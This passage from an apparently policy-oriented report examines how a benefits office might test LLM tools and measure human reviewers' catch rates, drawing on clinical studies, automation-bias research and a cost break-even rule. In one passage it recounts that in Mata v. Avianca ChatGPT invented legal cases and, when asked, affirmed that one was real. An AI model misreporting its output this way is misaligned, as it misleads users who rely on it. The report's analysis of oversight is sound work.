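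Each type of work needs its own test cases, because a tool can score high on one and low on another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 items that physicians wrote using Chinese-language material. The models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of medical guidelines, between 0.292 and 0.658 on standardised patient scenarios, and between 0.182 and 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. Their ranking changed from one level to the next. In the real-world scenarios, the models were reasonably good at identifying the clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it with evidence (0.165) or turning it into a recommendation (0.160). A benefits tool with the same weakness would state the savings limit correctly and find the claimant's savings in the file but get the entitlement wrong,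 an error that test questions about the rules alone would miss.

Test cases also need reliable answers, and past records may not supply them. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) compared medication reviews that staff had coded as finding a problem with reviews coded as finding none. Patients' medication changed within three months at almost the same rate in both groups, 30.8% and 30.2%, so the codes could not serve as an answer key. Instead, an experienced clinician who had not helped build the tool judged every case. The benefits office would be wise to reread a sample of its old decisions before treating them as correct.

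### Several wordings for each case

The office can run each case with several wordings of the same request, which reveals some mistakes without an answer key. If two wordings produce different dates for the same change of address, at least one date is wrong. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. Boban's framework recommends it for predictive models and gives the example of a medical image whose classification should not change radically when its brightness changes by 5%. The method misses any mistake that all the wordings produce, and on long summaries it will also pick up harmless differences in emphasis.

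The source of the wordings matters more than their number. Software can produce fifty paraphrases of a tester's prompt, and all of them may be as complete and polite as the original. Strong models cope better with odd wording than with missing or late details, so the office would learn more from one version that omits the summary's purpose and another that spreads the request over three messages than from a dozen more paraphrases.

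Stanford's ratings suggest that the form of a request may matter too. Replies got a thumbs-up 77.3% of the time when clinicians asked a question and 67.3% when they asked for a summary, even though both kinds of prompt can seek the same patient history. But clinicians chose their own wording, and those who typed "summarize" may have expected more. Testing both wordings on the same patients would separate the effect of wording from that of clinicians' expectations.

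### Trials and pilots with real users

Testers can also set the task and let real users write the prompts. Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, did this in a trial of Scout, a tool that searches patients' records in answer to typed questions and links each claim to its source. In the trial, described in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout* by Gao, Balu and colleagues, senior physicians from seven specialties each devised a realistic task, such as preparing a case for a meeting of cancer specialists, and chose ten patient charts for it. Twenty staff each worked through ten charts, five with Scout and five with the record system alone. Whether they began with Scout was decided at random. They wrote their own prompts and had to check Scout's output. The physician who had devised the task then scored the finished work without knowing whether the participant had used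 Scout.

With Scout, the average time per case fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. On scales from 0 to 10, the finished work scored 0.84 points higher for completeness. Accuracy and relevance were about the same, and the results ruled out a loss of half a point, the largest the researchers had decided in advance to accept. Participants still felt they had performed slightly worse with Scout, so their opinions alone would have misled Duke about their work.

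A trial like this shows users' wording, follow-up questions and checking together, which simulated users do not reproduce well. The tasks still came from the testers. Each specialty had only two to six participants, and the one physician who scored their work had also written the cases. The trial can therefore support a conclusion about Scout overall but not about any single specialty.

Duke let users choose their own tasks in a pilot that ran alongside the trial. Between 22 September and 31 December 2025, 213 staff sent Scout 6,641 queries. GPT-5.2 sorted these into categories the team had drawn up after talking to early users, and 54% were requests for broad summaries or reviews of a chart. Others were for much longer jobs than those in the trial, such as filling in large registry forms. Duke's categories are easier to use than 849 clusters, but a request nobody foresaw has no category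 of its own, so someone should regularly read the queries that fit badly.

Of these methods, only a pilot can reveal an unexpected task before general release. Its main weakness is that volunteers tend to be keen, and their requests may not be typical. The benefits office could reduce this problem by choosing pilot users at random from its list of caseworkers, including some who would rather not take part.

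### Tests built from real queries

Prompts from a pilot or an earlier tool can become a permanent test. The office draws a random sample, removes personal details and has specialists decide what a good reply must contain. A team from NYU Langone Health published a comparison in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 that included real questions from physicians. It compared two specialised tools for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The general models did better in all three parts of the study, as heise's *Medicine* also reports.

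EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* gives scores for the first two parts. The third part used 100 questions from physicians about diagnosis, treatment, medication, guidelines and clinical workflows.

| | Licensing exam questions | Realistic health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% |
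| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

In this study, the exam questions were enough to show that the general models were ahead, but they understated the lead. The best general model scored about 8 points higher than the best specialised tool on the exam and about 25 points higher in the conversations. Different models also came first on the two tests, so a hospital choosing between Gemini and GPT could have chosen differently depending on which test it looked at.

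A hundred real queries can separate tools that differ a lot, but they cover only a small part of how a tool is used. A type of request that makes up 1% of queries has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of not appearing among them. If clinicians' requests were as varied as Stanford's 849 clusters, 100 queries would miss at least 749 of the clusters. Most of those would be rare, but rare requests can still be dangerous, so an office that builds its test from logs should add cases by hand for the mistakes it fears most.

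Logs also record only what people asked of an earlier tool. If caseworkers learned that the old chat tool could not read scanned letters, they will have stopped asking about them, and a test built from the logs will contain few such requests.

### Graders who know the user's situation

A logged prompt contains only what the user typed, and a grader may need to know more to judge the reply. For example, a user asks how to get in shape for a big event, and the model suggests a moderate cut in calories. That advice suits a healthy 27-year-old runner but could harm a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

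In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. They wrote general questions about health and money, modelled on Reddit posts, and collected answers from three models. Professionals from both fields described imaginary clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, based on problems such as debt, illness and isolation. A grader then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a client profile and once for each client. The table shows the average scores for identical answers.

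| Topic and model | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| Money, GPT-5 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Money, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Money, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

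On this scale 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. Without a profile, the grader in effect scored as if the client were someone with few problems. The grader was a model, OpenAI's o3, and the researchers did not check its scores against those of human experts, so the size of the two-point drop is uncertain. The evidence that scores fell for vulnerable clients is stronger, because they fell with all three models on both topics.

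Users might close the gap by describing their situation in the prompt. To test this, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. For the most vulnerable clients, the score rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile. Results did not differ significantly between the facts that professionals thought most relevant and those that ordinary users said they would mention, since the two lists were nearly the same. People may disclose less in practice than they say they would.

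The benefits office's caseworkers have the claimant's file, so a grader can read it alongside the reply. Replies from a public chatbot are harder to grade because there is no file showing the person's circumstances. If someone asks how to repay an overpaid benefit, "pay it back in full as soon as you can" may be sound advice for a person with savings but bad advice for one who is behind with the rent. Graders would need several claimant profiles for each question, which multiplies the work, so the office might use this method only for topics such as debt and sanctions.

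### Sampling the log after release

All the tests above stop at release, but the way people use the tool changes afterwards. The office can keep drawing random replies from its log for people to check. The caseworker has already used these replies, so the checks measure the error rate but, unlike a review of each output before use, don't prevent the errors.

Small samples will miss quite large changes. Suppose the office checks 200 replies a month and finds 10 errors in the first month and 20 in the second. The true rate may have doubled from 5% to 10%, but chance alone could just about produce a difference this large. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, the office would need to check about 430 replies each month. It can save effort by checking more of the riskier task types and weighting the results by each type's share of use.

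Software can check many more replies than people can, as at Stanford, but its verdicts also need checking. Duke adapted the same published scoring method for Scout, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and compared its verdicts with the charts for five outputs. The software divided these into 187 claims and flagged 17 as unsupported. Gao and colleagues found that the chart did support 11 of the 17. Sometimes the software missed a passage that Scout had correctly cited, and sometimes it treated a fair paraphrase as an error. Two of the remaining six claims were true but had no proper citation.

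If Stanford's scorer made false alarms at the same rate, the 2.33 unsupported claims it found per summary would fall to about 0.8. That rate comes from five outputs and a different judge, so it doesn't justify correcting Stanford's figure, but it is a good reason for people to check some of Stanford's flags.

The software passed the other 170 claims, and all of them were supported. By the rule of three, up to 1.8% of passed claims could still be wrong, and that limit may be higher because the 170 came from only five outputs. Software that rarely misses an error but often raises false alarms is still useful for screening. People can check everything it flags, plus a small random share of what it passes.

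User comments reveal problems that error counts miss. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) sorted 107 comments on a tool that works from transcripts of consultations. Twenty-two were about controls and session handling, such as a recording that the user could not stop while it was paused. Others complained that the tool had attributed remarks to the wrong speaker. The team rewrote the prompt to distinguish between patient, clinician and family, and those complaints fell sharply. Complaints can also fall because users stop reporting problems, and few users comment. At Duke, only 4.2% of Scout's replies received a rating, and 62.5% of those ratings were positive.

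Boban's framework adds an automatic alert when recent inputs differ from earlier ones by more than a set amount. The alert takes less work because nobody has to read the replies, and the office can use it to decide when to draw an extra sample. It will not detect a drop in quality if the requests stay the same.

### Testing again when something changes

The office needs a stored set of test cases to rerun when the model, the prompt or the data change. Gao and colleagues are building one from outputs that clinicians have checked, and clinicians add cases for each new use of Scout. Boban's framework also calls for version control, because a team can't reproduce a fault in a reply if it can't tell which model and prompt produced it.

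The overall score on a retest can stay the same even when the tool makes new mistakes. If a new model fixes 20 of the benefits office's 1,200 test cases and breaks 20 others, the error rate stays at 2%, but caseworkers will see mistakes on cases the tool used to handle correctly. The office should list the cases that passed before and now fail. It also has to update the answer key when the rules change. Otherwise, if the government raises the savings limit, the test will mark correct replies wrong and accept replies that use the old limit.

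For an open chat, rerunning stored prompts shows whether a change has damaged what used to work, but users may write differently for the new version, so the office also needs to sample the log again a few weeks later. Growth in use is another reason to take new samples. By July 2026, according to Shah Lab, ChatEHR's chat had more than 3,400 active users and more than 150,000 sessions, up from 23,000 sessions in its first three months. Stanford's published figure of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary comes from those three months, so more than four-fifths of the sessions came later.

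## How many errors does human review catch?

Sampling the log after release does not prevent errors, so someone has to check each reply beforehand to stop them from doing harm. How much this helps depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects. If 1,000 replies contain 50 errors, reviewers who catch 80% of them leave 10, and reviewers who catch 40% leave 30. An instruction to check the output, like the one DWP gives its staff, does not show what share of errors reviewers catch.

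### What experiments have measured

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues therefore planted the errors themselves. They asked 162 US adults, recruited online, to each judge 15 answers to questions about three news articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it recommended. About 30% of the answers were plausible falsehoods that a model had written on request. One group could consult the whole article, another saw three paragraphs that search software had matched to the answer, and the last saw an explanation from an AI model that the researchers had told to justify the answer.

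The catch rate can be calculated from the published averages, which give the share of answers each group accepted and the share it judged correctly. People with the whole article judged 85.7% of answers correctly and accepted 71.5%. Both figures include the right answers that people accepted, so the 14.2-point difference is the wrong answers they caught minus the wrong answers they accepted. Wrong answers made up 30% of the total, so people caught 22.1 of those 30 points, or 74%.

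| What people could consult | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Time per correct judgement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds | 4.1 |
| Three matched paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds | 4.2 |
| AI explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 seconds | 4.2 |

People given the AI explanation missed most of the errors but felt as confident as the other groups. Their overall accuracy, 81%, was not significantly lower than the others' because they accepted nearly all the right answers. An office that scored its reviewers on overall accuracy would not notice the problem.

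Office workers may catch fewer errors than these rates suggest. The researchers excluded a person's judgement on an article if that person had not opened the material, so the figures cover only people who looked. Some errors were also easy to check, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. On the other hand, participants had less reason than a caseworker to care about the result, and the explanations came from a small model told to argue for the answer.

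Professionals can do worse when the answer is a matter of judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They saw a suggested rating for each and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%.

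These figures are not exactly catch rates, since a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong rating. But the radiologists had the full image in front of them, so having the source at hand does not always ensure that a reviewer catches an error. An article states where a study took place, whereas reading a mammogram takes judgement that a suggestion can sway, and casework includes both kinds of check.

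Records of live use are harder to interpret because nobody knows which outputs were wrong. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI drafts for replies to patients' messages. In one live study, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In two others, they used 12% and 20% of drafts. Low use doesn't necessarily mean strict review, because clinicians also drop drafts that are too long or have the wrong tone, and a wrong draft may be among the few they send unchanged. Missing an error could be serious, since about 7% of drafts for cancer patients in a simulated study could have led to severe harm or death.

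Checking drafts can also use up the time they were meant to save. In one of the live studies, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading and no less time replying. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, makes the same point.

Court cases can't show what share of false citations lawyers catch, because judges never see the ones removed before filing. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The lawyer who used ChatGPT had asked it whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. The colleague who signed the brief had not read the cases. Irons and colleagues note that such incidents have led to policies that make the user responsible for accuracy. Anyone with a legal database can find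 out in a minute or two whether a case exists, so the missed errors suggest that some people do not check at all.

### Why people accept wrong output

Researchers call this tendency automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The bias leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system did not flag. They may miss the signs of an error or think the system's judgement is better than their own. According to the report, the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

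Early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later, so a caseworker who sees no errors at first may have stopped looking for them by the time one appears. This is more likely with a more accurate tool. If 5% of the benefits tool's replies are wrong, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the first 20 she sees contain no errors. If the office improves the tool until 2% are wrong, the chance rises to 67%.

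People also search less well for things that rarely appear. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Looking for objects differs from checking text, but the finding suggests that catch rates will be lower in practice than in the two experiments above, where about 30% of the outputs were wrong. A better tool still usually leaves fewer errors after review, but the reduction is smaller than it would be if reviewers always caught the same share of errors.

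False alarms also matter more when errors are rare. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers performed like the people who had the whole article. If 50 of 1,000 replies were wrong, they would catch 37 of those and reject 87 correct replies. Most of their objections would be mistaken, and each would take up someone's time. Reviewers who keep finding that the tool was right may stop objecting.

Showing people the evidence helps more than showing them an argument. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper mainly about AI models that check software for security flaws, summarises earlier research on people, which found that explanations can make over-reliance worse but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. That fits the results of Irons and colleagues. Three paragraphs of evidence made an answer quick to check, while the explanation gave people a verdict they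 could adopt without checking.

Links from each claim to its source, like those in Duke's Scout, should work in a similar way to the matched paragraphs if people open them. A summary with 20 claims would take about 15 minutes to check at the speed of the people who had the whole article, and 11 minutes at the speed of those with paragraphs, a saving of only about four minutes. The search software had also found the paragraphs in short articles, not in a 200-page file.

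Besides evidence, reviewers need time, relevant expertise and the authority to challenge the output, according to UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a guide based on the rollout of Assist. In one of its invented examples, a hiring manager must check an AI tool's scores for job applications. She finds every score plausible and changes none, partly because she assumes that her employer would not supply an unreliable tool. A good score in the central test could have the same effect on caseworkers if the office announces it without saying which tasks the test covered.

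### Missing facts

In the experiment with the news articles, every error appeared on the screen, where a reader could check it against the article. A summary can also be wrong because it leaves something out, for example a change of address. The reviewer then has nothing to check, and she can notice the omission only if she knows what the file contains, which usually means reading it.

Some of the evidence on omissions comes from a test of AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information. The test involved AI reviewers rather than caseworkers, and the catch rate for omissions can't be calculated without knowing how many the systems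 found. Litvak also did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to everything. But people face the same difficulty with omissions, since a deleted sentence leaves no wrong words to notice.

Aids that speed up checking can make this worse. Links and matched paragraphs lead the reviewer to support for what the summary states, never to facts it leaves out. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people working from extracts were faster than people with the full text but missed more key information. In their own experiment, the type of support made no difference to accuracy on short answers such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They also scored a little higher than people with paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance.

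The benefits office can make some omissions easier to catch by requiring a fixed output format. If the system prompt requires a line for each change of address, or "none found" if there are none, a caseworker can check a "none found" by searching the file for addresses. This works for a summary with a fixed structure, but less well in an open chat, where the form of each reply depends on the request.

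### When output grows faster than reviewers' time

Software companies reached this problem early, because AI tools sped up coding and colleagues normally read each change before it goes into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study used records of 196,212 proposed changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

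| Share of proposed changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved much of the extra work without it.

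He and colleagues did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. Fewer comments could also mean there was less to criticise, and the share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise. But reversals miss many defects, including those nobody has found yet. The study covered one company with a generous AI budget, so other workplaces may see a smaller rise in volume.

Studies of other developers partly support this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) warns that the review load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews, and reports that one company, StrongDM, instructs its AI agents that humans must not review the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no signs of AI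 use, and the typical rate for AI-written changes was about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

The Home Office tells asylum decision-makers to read all the evidence as well as the AI summary. This protects against omissions in the summary only if they have time to do it. If managers raise the number of cases per day because summaries save time, decision-makers will have less time for the reading that would reveal a bad summary.

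### Does the person who wrote the prompt check better?

In an open chat, the person who asked for the reply usually checks it, and she has the clear advantage of knowing what she wanted. A caseworker preparing an appeal will notice that a summary lacks the dates of phone calls, even if she never mentioned the appeal in her prompt. A colleague who sees only the prompt and the reply might not notice the omission.

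She may also repeat the prompt's mistake when she checks. If she asks for everything since March, forgetting that the claimant moved in February, the tool can answer her request perfectly and she will find nothing wrong. Government Communications describes an imagined researcher, Jordan, who asks a tool to summarise findings that show a policy's benefits. The tool does so and plays down the other findings. Jordan is satisfied because the summary matches what he already believed, and months later the decision-makers who relied on it have to revise their choices. A reader who had started from the research instead of the prompt would have been more likely to notice what was missing.

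No published experiment appears to have given the same faulty outputs to the prompt's writer and to another checker and compared how many errors each caught. The nearest evidence is about how often people accept AI suggestions. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), people writing with AI help accepted 49% of its suggestions when the tool had based them on passages they had highlighted, and 31% when it had not. They also edited less when the suggestions were based on their highlights. They may have trusted the text more because it reflected their own choices, or it may have been more useful to them. The experiment did not test whether they missed errors.

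A caseworker who feels ownership of AI-generated text might check it more carefully because her name is on the decision, or she might defend it as she would her own writing. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the stories that a model produced from them. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) reports that some people had adapted a tool so much that they regarded it as "their AI", and that people now produce output they cannot fully evaluate.

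The benefits office could settle the question for its own tool in a few days. Caseworkers would work in pairs, each writing a prompt for a file and then checking the replies to both prompts. Testers would plant some errors in the replies and separately note anything the prompts had left out. Writers would probably do better at catching replies that miss their purpose, and their partners at catching gaps that the prompt caused. If so, the office should have the writer check every reply against her purpose and a colleague check a sample against the file before seeing the prompt.

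A second person helps only if they check the work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the lawyer who signed the brief had not written the prompts and had no stake in them, but he relied on his colleague without checking, just as his colleague had relied on ChatGPT.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Many public bodies answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that take this approach and argued that it can do harm.

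Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made solely by machine, and Green objects that an agency can comply by having someone approve the output without looking at it. Another 14 stress that officials may override the algorithm. But people often override it in the wrong cases, as when American judges detained defendants who had been recommended for release based on a risk score. The other seven require "meaningful" oversight, which they describe as review by someone who can disagree with the system, understands it and does not depend on it. The evidence Green reviews suggests that explanations can raise people's trust in wrong recommendations, and that automation bias persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify.

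If reviewers cannot do what the policy assumes, the requirement gives an agency a reason to adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to fix or reject, and it shifts blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed careless detective work. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, since they chose a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96% of the time. In the benefits office, a caseworker who misses a false date would be blamed for the decision, although her managers chose the tool and the number of claims she handles each day.

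Green argues that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one. Green's examples are mostly predictions and face matches, which limits how far the argument applies. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will commit another crime, but a caseworker can confirm a date in a summary much faster than she could have written the summary. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, ordinary people who had the source in front of them caught about three-quarters of the wrong answers. Green's point holds for omissions, because a caseworker can be sure that nothing is missing only by doing the reading that the tool was meant to save her.

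Green argues that an agency should have to justify a tool in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and get public approval before using it. Green does not conclude that agencies should let algorithms decide alone. Several methods could produce the evidence Green asks for or improve the review.

Green accepts that people do better when they make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. A caseworker could note the main facts from the file before opening the summary. This takes up much of the time the summary saves, so the office might require it only for appeals and other high-stakes work. Green doubts that training and better design can remove the problem altogether. Training, such as the video that Stanford requires before clinicians use ChatEHR, can weaken automation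 bias but not eliminate it.

To measure how many errors reviewers catch, the office can plant known errors in some replies, record whether the reviewer notices, and correct them before anyone acts on them. If reviewers catch 28 of 40, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of about 55% to 82%. The planted errors should copy real ones from the log, including deleted facts, and they should be rare. If testers plant an error in every third reply, reviewers will become more alert than usual, and the measured rate will be too high.

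**Independent second readers.** If two people check separately and each catches 70% of errors, together they should catch 91%, because the second would find 70% of the 30% that the first missed. This holds only if the errors the first misses are no harder for the second to catch. Suppose 20 of the office's 50 errors are omissions and neither reader opens the file. Each catches 24 of the 30 visible errors, which is 48% of the total. The formula for independent readers predicts that together they will catch 73%, but they will catch only about 58%, because readers can't find omissions from the summary alone. The second reader's check is probably even less independent if they can see that the first has approved the reply.

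The office can also estimate the catch rate without planting errors, by having two readers check the same batch. Suppose one reader finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, and 18 are the same. The first reader caught 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If she caught 75% of all the errors in the batch, there are 40 in total. The two readers found 36 different errors between them, so about four remain. This estimate of the catch rate is too high if some errors are hard for both readers to spot, so the office would still need to plant omissions to learn how many missing facts its reviewers overlook.

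## How much review should a tool get at each degree of central control?

Most of the figures the benefits office needs to decide how much checking to pay for are now available. It has the error rate from its central test, a wider range for open use, and a catch rate it can measure by planting errors. A tool that runs only prompts the office wrote and tested seems to need less checking than one that accepts anything a caseworker types. The argument for this has four steps:

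1. The less an office knows about a tool's error rate, the more of its output people should check.
2. A central test reduces that uncertainty only for the tasks it covered.
3. Coverage falls as users control more of the prompt.
4. Review should therefore increase as central control decreases.

### Do the premises hold?

An output is worth checking because it may be wrong and a mistake would do harm. Uncertainty about a tool's error rate is a poor reason on its own. If the office knows that one tool is wrong 30% of the time and that another is wrong between 0% and 4% of the time, it should check the first tool more, even though it knows that tool's error rate exactly. Uncertainty matters mainly because a wide range can include very high error rates, and because the office finds the true rate by checking outputs. Finding the true rate is useful only if it could change what the office does.

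The claim that a test reduces uncertainty only for what it covered follows almost directly from the coverage formula. If anything, the claim overstates the test's value, because even on covered requests the error rate rose from 2% to 5% once caseworkers wrote the prompts.

Central testing usually covers less of a tool's use when users write the prompts, but how much less depends on what they use the tool for. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, analysed 80,465 requests that 2,635 staff sent to Scout, Duke Health's records tool, over 11 months. The requests contained 46,485 different prompts, too many to test one by one. Yet 27% of requests used a prompt that staff had also run, word for word, on another patient's record, and another 19% used prompts that staff had saved for reuse. Testers could therefore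 collect the prompts behind almost half of the requests and test the most common ones. Coverage can also fall for a tool with a fixed prompt if it starts to receive a new kind of file.

Before release, the office has no log to read, so it can use the degree of central control to estimate coverage. After release, it can measure coverage and error rates directly and should rely on those.

The argument also depends on reviewers catching errors. Catch rates in the experiment with news articles ranged from 41% to 81%, depending on what people could consult, so the same amount of checking can catch about twice as many errors in one office as in another.

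### A break-even rule

The office can combine these quantities in one comparison. It should review every output when

**error rate × catch rate × cost of a missed error > cost of one review**

The left side is the average saving from one review. Suppose a review costs £4 in caseworker time, a missed error costs £200 on average, and reviewers catch 60% of errors. The break-even error rate is then 4 ÷ (0.6 × 200), or about 3.3%. The table applies these figures to 40,000 outputs a year, which would cost £160,000 to review in full.

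| Version of the case-file tool | Error rate | Errors reviewers would catch in a year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt, low end of range | 1.3% | 312 | £62,400 |
| Fixed prompt, high end | 3.0% | 720 | £144,000 |
| Open chat, low end of range | 3.5% | 840 | £168,000 |
| Open chat, high end | 33.5% | 8,040 | £1,608,000 |

Full review of the fixed-prompt version would cost more than it saved across the whole range from the central test. Full review of the open version would just pay for itself even at the low end of its range, which assumes that every reply to an untested request is right. This calculation ignores false alarms. If reviewers wrongly rejected 9% of correct outputs, as people with the whole article did, and each rejection cost another £4 to sort out, the break-even rate would rise to 3.6%. The open version's more realistic range, based on the office's check of 60 replies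 to untested requests, is 6% to 11%, well above both break-even rates.

The rule is all-or-nothing, and manufacturers have debated a similar one for decades. Baudin (2017), a manufacturing consultant, recounts that the quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming denounced sampled inspection in 1986 as a waste of money that guaranteed some customers would get defective products. Deming proposed a tipping point between inspecting nothing and inspecting everything, equal to the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of letting a defective one through. The office's rule adds the catch rate, because people checking text miss more than a gauge does.

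According to SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material*, Deming's rule also assumes that the factory will test the final product before it leaves, and that a defective part will make the product fail that test. If the first inspection misses a defect, the factory has to do some rework, but the defect never reaches a customer. Nobody runs a final test on a benefits decision, so a false date in a summary can reach the claimant. The £200 therefore has to include the harm to that person as well as the staff time to correct the decision, which makes it the least certain number in the calculation.

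If reviewers catch only 41% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 4.9%, so the rule seems to call for less review when reviewers are worse at catching errors. But the rule only compares review with no review, and the tool may not be worth using in either case. Suppose a reply saves £8 of a caseworker's time and 8% of replies are wrong, the best estimate for the open chat. Without review, errors cost an average of £16 per reply. With full review at a 60% catch rate, the check costs £4 and the remaining errors cost £6.40, a total of £10.40. The office would lose money both ways, so it should improve the tool or stop using it for that work.

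### When a mistake costs more, or less

The cost of a mistake can matter more than the type of prompt in deciding how much review a tool should get. This table uses the same £4 review and 60% catch rate.

| Cost of a missed error | Break-even error rate | Fixed prompt (1.3% to 3.0%) | Open chat (6% to 11%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | 13.3% | No full review | No full review |
| £100 | 6.7% | No full review | Unclear |
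| £200 | 3.3% | No full review | Full review |
| £300 | 2.2% | Unclear | Full review |
| £1,000 | 0.7% | Full review | Full review |

At its measured error rate of 2%, the fixed-prompt tool needs full review once a missed error costs more than about £333. A wrong date in team meeting notes may cost far less, while a wrong date that ends someone's payments may cost far more. "Unclear" in the table means that the break-even rate lies within the range of possible error rates. These are the cases where the office would gain most from measuring the error rate more precisely.

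A tool with a fixed prompt can still need more than light human review. One example is a Stanford medical-records automation that looks for infections after surgery. Users do not write its prompt, but a person reviews the cases it flags. Shah and colleagues describe it as a screen that flags patients generously so that it misses few, with a target that trained reviewers confirm only about one flag in ten. Even so, it cuts chart review by 40%, according to Shah Lab.

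A false flag takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, while a missed infection may never reach the hospital's reports. The hospital can apply the break-even rule separately to flagged and unflagged charts. Even with nine flags in ten wrong, full review of the flagged charts is clearly worth it. If one in 500 unflagged charts hides an infection, reviewers would spot 90% of these infections, and each check costs £4, full review of the unflagged charts would be worthwhile only if a missed infection cost more than about £2,200. Below that figure, checking a sample is enough to show whether the screen has started to miss more infections. The benefits office could treat a line reading "no changes of address found" in the same way.

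### Sampled review as an alarm

Checking a sample of the fixed-prompt tool's output is worthwhile only because the error rate might not stay at 2%. The tool produces about 3,300 outputs a month. At a 2% error rate, a random sample of 300 contains about 6 errors, and the other 3,000 contain about 60 that nobody looks for. Finding 6 errors is not enough to justify the check.

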